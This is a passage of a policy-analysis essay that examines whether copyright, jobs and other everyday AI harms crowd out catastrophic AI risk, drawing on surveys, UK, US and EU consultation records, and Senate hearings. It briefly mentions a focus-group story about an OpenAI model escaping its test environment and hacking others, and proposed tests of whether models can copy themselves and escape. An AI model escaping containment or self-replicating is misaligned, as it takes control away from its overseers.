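Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are advocacy and campaign organisations. They believe AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand rules against it, so their paper is partly an argument for a campaign strategy.

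The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. The researchers used these choices to score every message.

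Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction scored higher than existential risk, which matters because the frontier-risk agenda covers biological weapons as well as loss of control, and lawmakers may find the weapons risk easier to explain to voters.

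A forced choice can show which messages people prefer to others, but not whether a message about jobs makes anyone care less about extinction. A message that finishes last may still persuade some people, and people who pick a message in a survey may not act on it. In the study's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat to their own jobs with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

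Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about everyday harms can create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, an effect they call "spillover". Their main example is the reaction to news that teenagers had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. A legislature that wanted to prevent such deaths might require developers to test models before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for harm, and safety researchers want much the same rules for the most capable models.

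But a legislature might just as easily set a minimum age for using chatbots and stop there. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this and say campaigners would have to deliberately link each harm to wider rules. Copyright seems less promising than chatbot safety for this purpose. A licensing rule pays authors but does not require anyone to test a model. However, a duty to disclose training data might help safety researchers a little.

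The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that the public considered AI less important than war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. Even the popular themes may therefore not make AI a priority, and the creators' campaigns and the frontier-risk groups may both lose more attention to subjects outside AI than to each other.

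More recent message testing supports combining the issues. In July and August 2026, the firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that one story worked with all of them. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small and these had no control group, but the participants were evidently willing to listen to a warning about catastrophe while still worrying about jobs.

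### Newspapers, searches and Congress

In 2023, soon after the extinction statement, Grunewald checked public records for signs that warnings about extinction were distracting from AI's present harms. Grunewald found that searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown since the warnings became prominent, and that organisations working on present harms were still receiving grants. Swoboda and colleagues rely on this work for several of their replies.

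Copyright was a partial exception. Searches for it rose over the period, but in Grunewald's statistical model, higher interest in existential risk was associated with lower-than-expected interest in copyright. Grunewald assumed that no unmeasured event affected both, but admitted this was unrealistic. The evidence also covers only a few months, before most of the political fights over copyright began, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

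Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, 74 were really about it. Three researchers read these 74 and decided whether the main argument concerned a short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition, or a long-term one, meaning a hypothetical or existential threat. They counted 31 pieces on short-term risk, 11 on long-term risk and 32 on neither.

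After ChatGPT's release, writers published more about both short-term and long-term AI risk, with a larger increase for short-term risk. Coverage of the whole subject seems to have grown, rather than one risk displacing the other, but the numbers are tiny, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces. Some writers certainly saw the two risks as competing, as in a piece whose title translates roughly as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". One of the study's researchers had co-written that piece, so a colleague classified it.

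The most relevant finding for legislatures is that politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, of which three were about short-term risk and none was about long-term risk. At least in print, Swedish politicians showed hardly any concern about catastrophe, so there was little for another issue to crowd out.

Schiff studied Congress more directly, using about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. All came from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keywords to sort them into three frames, or ways of presenting AI: innovation and economic growth, ethics, and competition with other countries, chiefly China. A message could belong to more than one frame.

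Over the three years, the share of congressional messages about AI that focused on ethics rose from almost none to roughly half, and the share that focused on competition rose from almost none to about a quarter. Innovation remained prominent throughout. Members of Congress could therefore take up new ways of talking about AI without dropping the old ones, although a tweet takes much less time than a hearing.

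Schiff then asked whether public attention predicted congressional attention, first using an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model. This kind of model predicts a series of numbers from its own history, which can include past values, the changes between them, and the errors in earlier predictions. If members of Congress post a little more about AI every month, the model accounts for that trend. The researcher can then check whether weeks with unusually many public messages also had more congressional messages than the trend would suggest.

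When public messages rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a number usually varies, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages that week, a 22% increase over their average of 6.7. The increase was 20% for the innovation frame and 13% for ethics, though the ethics result could easily have been chance. There was almost no effect for competition.

The second method, vector autoregression, is a lagged time-series test that allows each group to influence the others. Schiff used one equation each for the public, Congress and the newspaper, and each equation included all three groups' figures from the previous two weeks. Schiff could then simulate a sudden rise in public messages and see how much congressional messages rose afterwards. Again, public attention led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition.

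If this still holds, a noisy campaign by musicians could lead Congress to pay more attention to AI as a whole, and frontier risk might get more attention as a result. Talking about the economy might also help creators, though Schiff's innovation frame was mostly about growth and productivity rather than losses like an illustrator's income. The ethics result is weaker evidence than it may sound, because members of Congress posted only about two messages a week on ethics, and a modest public influence would have been hard to detect.

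The dates are a bigger problem, because the data end almost three years before ChatGPT and cover a single presidency. People who used the "#AI" hashtag in 2018 were probably much keener on the technology than the voters who later heard about it from striking actors. Schiff's ethics frame also grouped safety with bias and human rights, and Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became popular only later. We therefore can't use the study to determine whether attention to one kind of harm reduced attention to another.

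### Worry and working time

The "finite pool of worry" is psychologists' term for the idea that people can worry about only so much. The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether a frightening new problem would reduce concern about an older one, climate change. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. Other studies did find a decline, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence mixed.

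In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues may have found part of the reason. They measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China, using surveys, Twitter and news coverage. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

AI could show a similar split between individuals and institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Hoes and Gilardi experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions, where officials also have to divide funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

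Lawmakers probably worry much as other people do. Hearing from a songwriter about copyright need not make a senator less afraid of engineered viruses, but the committee's staff may have time to draft only one bill that month.

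## What do the consultation records show?

Officials rarely publish how they divide their time between AI issues, but they do publish who responded to their consultations. In a consultation, a government department or agency publishes a list of questions, gives anyone a few weeks or months to answer, and later summarises the replies.

The table compares six consultations on AI. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications and information policy, ran one of them. A white paper is a document in which a government sets out policy plans.

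| Consultation | Main question | Replies and respondents | Creative sector | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU white paper on AI, 2020 | Which dangers of AI matter most, and which requirements should be mandatory? | 1,216. Of 505 organisations in a later study, 40% were businesses, 22% non-governmental organisations (NGOs), 17% academic and 22% other | No separate category | Not among the six concerns studied, though safety was |
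| UK Intellectual Property Office, 2021–22 | Should the law change on data mining, computer-generated works and inventions by AI? | 88, from creative, technology, drug, charity, academic and legal organisations | No share given | Outside its scope |
| UK white paper on AI, 2023 | Would a set of principles, applied by existing regulators, cover AI's risks? | 409, or 359 after cleaning. The largest groups were industry, unions and trade associations (132) and individuals (63) | 31 of 359 (9%) | "A few" raised existential risk |
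| US NTIA, 2023 | Which policies would support audits, assessments and certification of AI? | Over 1,440, about 1,250 of them from individuals and 175 from institutions | No share given | No figure in NTIA's overview |
| US Copyright Office, 2023 | What copyright issues does AI raise, and should Congress act? | Over 10,000 | No share given | Outside its scope |
| UK copyright and AI, 2024–25 | Which of four options should govern the use of protected works in training? | 11,520, of which 10,110 came online and 1,410 by email | A majority, but no percentage given | Outside its scope |

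Most of these totals are consistent with other published figures. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* reports that officials discarded 50 duplicate, blank or spam replies to the 2023 white paper, and both published breakdowns of the rest add up to 359. NTIA (2023) first announced roughly 1,447 comments, and its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) gives "over 1,440 unique comments". Kaufman (2023), in *The United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry on AI*, put the replies to the copyright inquiry at more than 9,000 in late November, before a second deadline. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence Study* gives the total after that deadline. The two British accounts of the 2024–25 consultation differ by two online replies.

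The descriptions of respondents are much less reliable. Only the 2023 white paper produced a number for the creative sector. Online respondents chose their own sector, while officials assigned one to those who replied by email, so a newspaper publisher might have been counted under "communications" or "other".

### What officials asked

The 11,520 replies on copyright and the "few" on existential risk do not show that creators outnumbered people worried about catastrophe by hundreds to one, because the government had asked the first group about copyright. A researcher who feared engineered viruses had no reason to tell the Intellectual Property Office which data mining rule to adopt. When some respondents to the 2021–22 consultation raised wider questions about the ethics of training data, officials ruled them out of scope.

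The 2023 white paper is a better test, because none of its 33 questions mentioned copyright or extinction. Officials asked, for example, whether the proposed principles would "cover the risks posed by AI technologies", and over half of those who answered agreed that they would if implemented effectively. A few respondents raised existential risk when a later question invited them to name any "missed opportunities, flaws, and gaps".

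That is surprisingly little. The consultation opened a week after the pause letter and closed three weeks after the extinction statement, so respondents could have read about both.

"A few" respondents could mean anything from a handful of people to about 35. Officials wrote that "some" meant between a tenth and a fifth of respondents, "a few" meant fewer than that and "a small number" meant fewer than ten. But they didn't use the terms consistently, and described the people who wanted stricter measures, such as a watchdog for the largest models, as "a small number" in the main text and "a few" in an annex.

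Counting mentions of extinction also understates support for the frontier-risk agenda. The white paper included three questions on foundation models, its term for large models that companies can adapt to many uses. Some respondents wanted mandatory audits and evaluations of these models, and a few supported moratoriums, bans or limits. Nearly half somewhat agreed that measuring computing power could help govern them, although half thought it a poor guide to which models need rules. We can't tell how many of these respondents had catastrophe in mind, because a publisher, for example, might want a mandatory audit to find out which books a developer had copied.

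### Copyright in consultations about risk

Creative organisations raised copyright in their replies to the 2023 white paper, although none of the consultation questions covered it. Officials noted that a number of these replies were identical or very similar and dealt largely with AI and copyright. They counted each one like any other reply.

The published list of respondents gives some idea of how organised the response was. It includes the record labels' trade body BPI, PRS for Music, Equity (the British performers' union), the Society of Authors, the Publishers Association, the National Union of Journalists and the Creators' Rights Alliance. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for AI Safety is on it. But the list covers only online replies, and either group could have sent one of the 150 emailed replies that officials kept in their analysis.

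Much the same happened in Washington, where NTIA asked 34 questions about how to hold AI developers accountable and many people replied about copyright. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) describes a submission on accountability and transparency in AI systems' "ingestion" of protected works. The Copyright Office also wrote to NTIA to describe its own work on AI.

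NTIA's staff read every comment, then left copyright almost entirely out of their report because the Copyright Office and the patent office were already studying it. They wrote about audits, disclosure and independent evaluation, as they had planned before the comments arrived. This is decent evidence against reframing, at least inside one agency. It also fits the prediction that two issues can both receive attention without competing if they are handled in separate venues. But an agency that was still choosing its subject might have reacted differently.

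Respondents shared some common ground that could have supported the frontier-risk agenda. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) reports a fair amount of support across groups for opening AI systems to more scrutiny. Respondents to the British white paper also strongly backed transparency, and many wanted developers to report what they had used to build and train their models.

In its February 2024 consultation response, the British government promised to explore ways for rightsholders to learn whether developers had used their work. It also said it was considering binding requirements for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. The possible requirements included risk management, which mattered to safety researchers, and transparency about training data, which mattered to both safety researchers and creators.

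Two exercises in 2024 focused more on frontier risks. President Biden's executive order had told the Commerce Department to seek views on the benefits and risks of "dual-use" models whose weights are widely available. The order defined these as models that could pose serious risks to security, so respondents to NTIA's request could hardly avoid the subject. Of the European Commission's four working groups on a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, one dealt with transparency and copyright and three with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

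### Counting template letters

Interest groups make it easy to reply to a consultation by writing a letter or a set of survey answers for members to submit, with or without changes. According to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), over 3,000 replies to the 2024–25 copyright consultation, or "just under a third", used such templates. Three thousand would be about a quarter of the total, so the true number was probably several hundred above 3,000.

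Response totals are a crude measure because they count a template letter the same as an original submission, and Kaufman notes that some replies to the American copyright inquiry ran to more than 100 pages. People who sign a template may still believe every word of it, and an illustrator with no legal training might reasonably rely on the Association of Illustrators to explain data mining. Even without the template replies, the British consultation would have nearly 8,000 responses, far more than the 2023 white paper received.

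These numbers are good evidence that organisations with existing membership lists could get thousands of people to write to a government department in ten weeks. As far as the official summaries show, frontier-risk groups did not do this in any of the six consultations. This is roughly what Olson's theory of organised interests would predict.

They are poor evidence of what the public thinks. Among those who answered the 2024–25 consultation online, the results were:

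- 88% wanted to require licences in all cases.
- 7% wanted no change to the law.
- 3% supported the government's preferred plan, an exception for data mining from which rightsholders could opt out.
- 0.5% supported an exception with no opt-out.
- 1.5% gave no preference.

The government attributed this partly to the large response from creators and the creative industries. People who had no strong feelings about copyright mostly didn't reply. American comments had a similar slant. IPWatchdog's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments on AI and Copyright* (2025) describes an analysis that used AI to classify them. In that analysis, the general public was strongly negative about AI's role in creative work, while experts were more divided.

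The large response also took up officials' time. The British government promised that a person would read every reply without help from AI, and about 80 officials and analysts worked on them. The readers were existing specialists in intellectual property who would probably not otherwise have been writing rules for testing frontier models, so the reading probably didn't crowd out that work. Any competition for attention was more likely among ministers and senior officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which shared responsibility for the consultation and was also in charge of AI safety policy.

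### Who agreed with whom

Written replies are more useful for finding out what organisations wanted, because they put each organisation's position on record. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records how far members of the creative industries' alliance agreed on each issue. Most opposed the government's preferred copyright exception for AI training and wanted developers to disclose their sources.

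The alliance split over digital replicas. Equity asked for new image rights and stronger rights for performers. The Council of Music Makers wanted a new right against unauthorised replicas, and record labels favoured an American bill that would create one. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, warned that even a narrow law could threaten freedom of expression. British film and television producers also cautioned against legislation. Technology companies generally thought existing law was sufficient, so the studios were closer to them on this issue than to the actors they employ.

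The technology side was also divided. Most of its respondents favoured one of the two exceptions for data mining, but some people in AI and research disliked the government's plan, the version with an opt-out, because other countries' rules were looser. Few of those the plan was meant to help supported it enthusiastically.

Consultation replies are a limited guide to alliances. An organisation may ask for more than it expects to get, or leave out a compromise it is discussing privately with ministers. Two organisations can also send the same letter without having worked together on anything else.

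### The study of European replies

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) makes the most systematic use of consultation data. It examines whether businesses were less worried about AI than other organisations and preferred looser rules. It uses replies to the European Commission's 2020 white paper, which preceded its AI Act proposal, because later consultations on the law received fewer submissions and covered narrower questions.

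The analysis covers 505 of the 1,216 replies, from 201 businesses and business associations, 109 NGOs, 85 academic institutions and 110 other organisations. It excludes 460 replies that did not identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens.

The Commission had asked people to rate various statements from 1 to 5. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each organisation's answers to six questions about possible harms, including danger to safety, discrimination and breaches of fundamental rights, to produce a score for concern. They averaged six more answers, about whether to make things such as human oversight and record-keeping mandatory, to produce a score for regulatory stringency. They then used regression, a method of estimating how an outcome varies with other factors, to predict the average scores for each group:

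| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Preferred stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted looser rules, but they still rated most of the proposed requirements as important. Technology companies scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, though that difference could be due to chance. The two groups wanted similarly strict rules. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

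With so many scores near the maximum, the scale can't distinguish an organisation that thinks mandatory oversight is a good idea from one that would give up something else to get it. Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales had the same weakness.

The categories also fit the established coalitions poorly. A record label and the AI company it is suing both count as businesses, although the label may want much stricter rules on training data. Trade unions are grouped with public authorities under "other". One union body wanted to ban any software that makes decisions about workers and cannot explain them, but the averages don't show whether unions as a whole held unusual views. None of the twelve questions concerned copyright or catastrophe, and the replies predate ChatGPT by more than two years.

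Tallberg and colleagues also considered whether some kinds of organisation were more likely to reply. Researchers disagree about how far EU consultations favour business, with some evidence that the bias is worse on technical subjects that get little public attention. Nobody has a list of all the organisations with an interest in AI, so nobody can check which are missing. Tallberg and colleagues are rightly cautious about applying their results to organisations that did not take part.

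### 88 replies and 11,520

Britain consulted twice on data mining, and ministers eventually dropped their plan both times. Comparing the two consultations may show whether the size of the response mattered.

The first consultation was small. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2022) reports 88 written replies, only 65 of which expressed a preference on data mining, and six roundtables with just over 60 people in total. Rightsholders generally wanted no change or better licensing, while users of their material wanted a wider copyright exception. In June 2022 ministers chose the option most favourable to AI developers, which would let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for any purpose. Rightsholders would not be able to opt out or charge for a mining licence.

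Rightsholders therefore lost the consultation but later won the reversal by other means. An observer reading the 88 replies would have had no reason to expect that reversal.

By December 2024 ministers had already moved towards the rightsholders. Their preferred plan now let creators opt out, and the list of options included requiring licences in all cases. The 2021 list had included better licensing but nothing that strict. So part of the 88% vote for compulsory licensing reflects an option that earlier respondents didn't have.

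The second consultation drew about 130 times as many replies as the first. In March 2026 the government said that an exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward. It cited respondents' strong views, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in the AI industry and in other countries. The campaign had also reached Parliament, where copyright became a major topic in debates on a data bill while the consultation was still open. Because several things could have influenced the decision, we can't tell how much the number of replies mattered.

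Almost nine in ten online respondents chose compulsory licensing, but ministers decided to gather more evidence instead of adopting it, so the volume of responses certainly did not decide the matter by itself. In 2022 officials had complained that respondents supplied almost no figures on licensing, and in 2026 the government still described the evidence on copyright's effect on AI development as limited and uncertain. Thousands of extra letters had made creators' opposition unmistakable but did little to settle the economic argument.

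Frontier risk is an even clearer example of an issue that gained ministers' attention without many letters. Only a few respondents to the 2023 white paper mentioned existential risk, yet Britain hosted the summit at Bletchley Park less than five months after the consultation closed. People worried about the most capable models had other ways to reach officials, including the government's roundtable on AI safety.

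## What did lawmakers and witnesses discuss in hearings?

Lawmakers choose their own questions at a hearing, whereas officials usually set the subject of a consultation before anyone replies. But lawmakers have little time to ask those questions. When the head of OpenAI testified to the US Senate in May 2023, each senator had seven minutes, so a senator who asked about songwriters had less time to ask about engineered viruses.

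### Six Senate hearings on AI oversight

That was the first of six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed all six hearings, which included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses.

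| Hearing | Main subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for Artificial Intelligence, May 2023 | General rules | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist |
| Principles for Regulation, July 2023 | Frontier risk | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
| Legislating on Artificial Intelligence, September 2023 | General rules | Executives from Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA; a law professor |
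| The Future of Journalism, January 2024 | News publishers | The heads of the News Media Alliance, the National Association of Broadcasters and the publisher Condé Nast; a journalism professor |
| Election Deepfakes, April 2024 | Elections | New Hampshire's secretary of state; the heads of three companies that work on synthetic media |
| Insiders' Perspectives, September 2024 | Safety inside AI companies | Former OpenAI and Google staff, a former OpenAI board member and a policy adviser |

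Frontier risk received a fair amount of attention in the six hearings. It was the main subject in July 2023 and an important one in September 2024, while the established coalitions had one hearing, on journalism. No songwriter, actor or union official testified. At least four of the 21 witnesses (Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell) signed the extinction statement.

Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and at one point says that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". But her table lists 21 people. Eight have only an industry affiliation, and two more, Marcus and Bengio, count as both academic and industry, which makes ten of 21, or just under half. The total is 13 if it includes everyone with a past or partial link to the industry, such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to criticise it.

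Leach grouped passages of testimony into themes, and three stood out. Witnesses and senators said that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with the country's values and interests. Russell, who has spent years warning about loss of control, also told senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. An NVIDIA executive and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle.

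Leach gives examples of each theme but no counts, and she did not code statements about copyright separately from statements about catastrophe, so we can't tell from her analysis which got more time. Her analysis does suggest another reason frontier-risk proposals struggled. Senators who think that AI is unstoppable, and that China will build it if America doesn't, are unlikely to support a moratorium, regardless of what musicians ask for.

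Critics have made opposite complaints about these hearings. Leach thinks they neglected current harms such as automated scams and pollution. In the podcast episode *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed what they saw as an alarmist fixation on "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe. But towards the end of the first hearing, Marcus told senators that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

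### Who raised what on 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), largely supports Marcus's account. Thirteen senators spoke at the hearing, which lasted almost three hours.

| Issue | Senators who raised it |
|---|---|
| Songwriters and artists | Marsha Blackburn at length; Amy Klobuchar briefly |
| News publishers | Klobuchar |
| Copyright or intellectual property in passing | Chris Coons, Peter Welch |
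| Jobs and economic upheaval | Blumenthal, Hawley, Welch |
| Elections or disinformation | Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Mazie Hirono, Welch |
| Catastrophe, or AI far beyond current systems | John Kennedy, Blumenthal, Hirono |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, but his questions were mostly about elections and personal data. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, but mostly asked about licences and lawsuits.

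Blackburn represents Tennessee, the home of country music. She had asked ChatGPT for a song that sounded like Garth Brooks and got what she called a different version of "Simple Man". She wanted Altman to promise that OpenAI would not train on artists' copyrighted work, or use their voices and likenesses, without consent. Altman replied that creators deserved control and should benefit from the technology, but he did not make that promise. She also asked whether he favoured something like SoundExchange, which collects royalties for musicians when digital services play their recordings, but he had not heard of it.

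Klobuchar spent the first half of her time on false information about polling places, then turned to local newspapers, which she said needed to be paid for their content instead of having it stolen. She and Kennedy had a bill to let news organisations bargain collectively with Google and Facebook. The bill was part of an older dispute with technology companies, and she now had AI as a new argument for it.

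Together, Blackburn and Klobuchar had about 14 minutes, some of which they used for privacy and elections. That is too little to explain why catastrophe received so little attention. Elections and social media each took more of the senators' time. If any subject crowded out catastrophe that morning, it was probably regret over Congress's failure to control social media. At least eight of the 13 senators mentioned that failure or said Congress should learn from it, and they kept returning to Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

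The clearest reframing was from extinction to jobs. Blumenthal read out an earlier remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Altman's reply was about jobs, but Marcus said that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Pressed again, Altman said only that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

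Within a few minutes, the discussion moved from a warning about extinction to retraining. Nothing in the transcript connects this shift to a union campaign, and Blumenthal may have found mass unemployment easier to picture. He did not dismiss the larger danger, and later in the hearing he said that the risk from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated.

Kennedy asked the most direct question about catastrophe. He told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to "kill all of us", and to name two or three reforms they would make. Altman proposed:

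- an agency to license the most capable models, with the power to withdraw a licence
- safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape
- audits by independent experts.

When Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should make a model subject to the licensing rules, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents.

This was most of the frontier-risk agenda, and several senators were interested, though often for other reasons. Graham wanted an agency because he thought consumers had no protection. Welch wanted one to protect privacy and intellectual property and to combat bias and disinformation. An agency with those purposes could also have tested models for dangerous abilities, so concern about copyright slightly strengthened the case for a regulator that safety advocates also wanted.

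Marcus and Blackburn also both wanted disclosure of training data, but for different reasons. Marcus said scientists need to know what a model was trained on before they can test it properly. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers.

The proposal for a six-month pause got little support. Hawley wondered whether it might give people time to write safety standards, but Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Booker said that nobody would pause. Neither Blumenthal nor Booker mentioned copyright, jobs or any other rival issue, which fits Leach's account of inevitability and competition with China.

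The written material that Blumenthal added to the record also contains little evidence of a creative-sector campaign. It includes a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute and a letter from a member of the union at Google's parent company, but nothing from a record label, publisher or performers' union. Creative-sector groups may have spoken to Blackburn's office privately. They also had less need to write to this subcommittee, because another handled copyright.

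### Separate rooms for copyright

The House of Representatives' subcommittee on intellectual property held its own AI hearing that week. According to Tech Brew's *Washington has eyes on AI, tech talent, and data sharing* (2023), academics and artists told the subcommittee about the use of copyrighted works in training and the wider effect of generative AI on creators.

Senator Coons, who chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property, said at Altman's hearing that he would hold sessions on patents in June and copyright in July. Witnesses at the copyright session on 12 July included a concept artist and a Universal Music executive. Less than two weeks later, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Amodei, Bengio and Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks.

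Crowell's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's briefing, counts the July hearing on frontier risk as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year and the second by Blumenthal's subcommittee. Two of the other three were the intellectual property sessions that Coons had announced. Intellectual property and Blumenthal's broader inquiry had therefore received two hearings each by the end of July, and the copyright session did not prevent the one on frontier risk.

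The copyright hearings seem not to have affected attention to frontier risk, which is more likely when separate subcommittees handle the two subjects. The separation was incomplete, since Coons chaired one subcommittee and sat on the other, and a senator preparing for a copyright hearing has less time to read about biological weapons. But Blumenthal was still interested in frontier risk after a summer of copyright hearings. In September he and Hawley published a framework for legislation that would have required licences for the most sophisticated general-purpose models and made developers disclose essential information about their training data.

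By the hearing on 12 September, senators were covering many topics, including accountability, authentication of content, children's safety, national security, the workforce, competition and intellectual property (Tiber Creek Group, *Oversight of AI*, 2023). Another Senate subcommittee held an AI hearing the same day (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023).

The only count that covers most of the year comes from Chamber of Progress, an industry group. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) describes how the group applied a topic model, software that sorts text by subject, to 28 congressional hearings on AI. Early in the year, lawmakers played deepfake recordings and discussed a new federal agency. By the end of the year, they were looking at specific harms and remedies in each sector. Republicans talked much more about China and American competitiveness, while Democrats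 talked more about discrimination, misinformation and labour.

The move away from a single agency was bad for the frontier-risk agenda, because no existing regulator was responsible for the most capable models. But the group has technology companies as partners, and its published summary gives no figures for copyright or catastrophe. Labour is the only one of the established coalitions' concerns it mentions.

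### The Insight Forums and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023 he and three colleagues held nine "Insight Forums", long discussions between invited guests and senators. The first had the most mixed group of guests, including technology executives, the president of the AFL-CIO, the head of the Writers Guild of America West and the chief lobbyist for the film studios.

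The later forums covered the subjects separately. One in early November was about the workforce. Another, on 29 November, was about transparency, intellectual property and copyright, and its guests included people from SAG-AFTRA and Sony Music. A week later, Bengio spoke at a forum whose title included the phrase "guarding against doomsday scenarios". The others covered innovation, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, and national security.

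Schumer's forums increased the Senate's carrying capacity, Hilgartner and Bosk's term for the number of issues an institution can attend to at once. Copyright and catastrophic risk each had a separate forum, so copyright did not have to displace catastrophic risk. But the forums had no power to amend or vote on a bill. They were also closed to the press and public, so the published statements show what guests had prepared but not how senators responded.

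In May 2024 Schumer's group published its roadmap, which made suggestions to Senate committees on subjects the forums had covered. The senators asked committees to consider legislation against unauthorised use of a person's voice and likeness. On training data, they suggested that committees review the Copyright Office's forthcoming reports and consider whether developers should have to disclose what they used.

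The senators treated frontier risk in much the same way. They wanted committees to support standards for testing models and work out when to require developers to have a model evaluated before release. They also wanted a better definition of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) and an assessment of how likely and how dangerous it was.

The roadmap gave neither performers nor safety researchers a binding rule, only a list of issues for committees to study. Its most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. The senators had listened to both groups, but they were more willing to set a figure for innovation than for anything either group wanted.

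Tikhonovsky's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* reports that the AI measures Congress passed in December 2024 mostly directed defence agencies to start pilot programmes and other initiatives to help the government adopt AI. The measures did not substantially regulate its use.

### British committees and the balance of risks

Parliament began discussing frontier risk soon after the pause letter. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in a 2023 debate on a data protection bill. He argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe, so that users would not have to prove they had been harmed. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones dismissed the government's white paper as "toothless exhortation".

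The Commons science committee took a broad view. In an interim report in August 2023 it set out twelve challenges for anyone governing AI:

- bias, privacy and misrepresentation
- access to data and to computing power
- systems that nobody can fully explain, and open-source models
- intellectual property, liability and employment
- international coordination and existential risk.

The committee included copyright, jobs and extinction in a list of twelve issues and did not ask ministers to choose between them. It wanted a focused AI bill in the next King's Speech. Listing the issues together is a good way to avoid reframing the debate around one of them, but it is little help to a minister who has time for one bill and must decide what to put in it.

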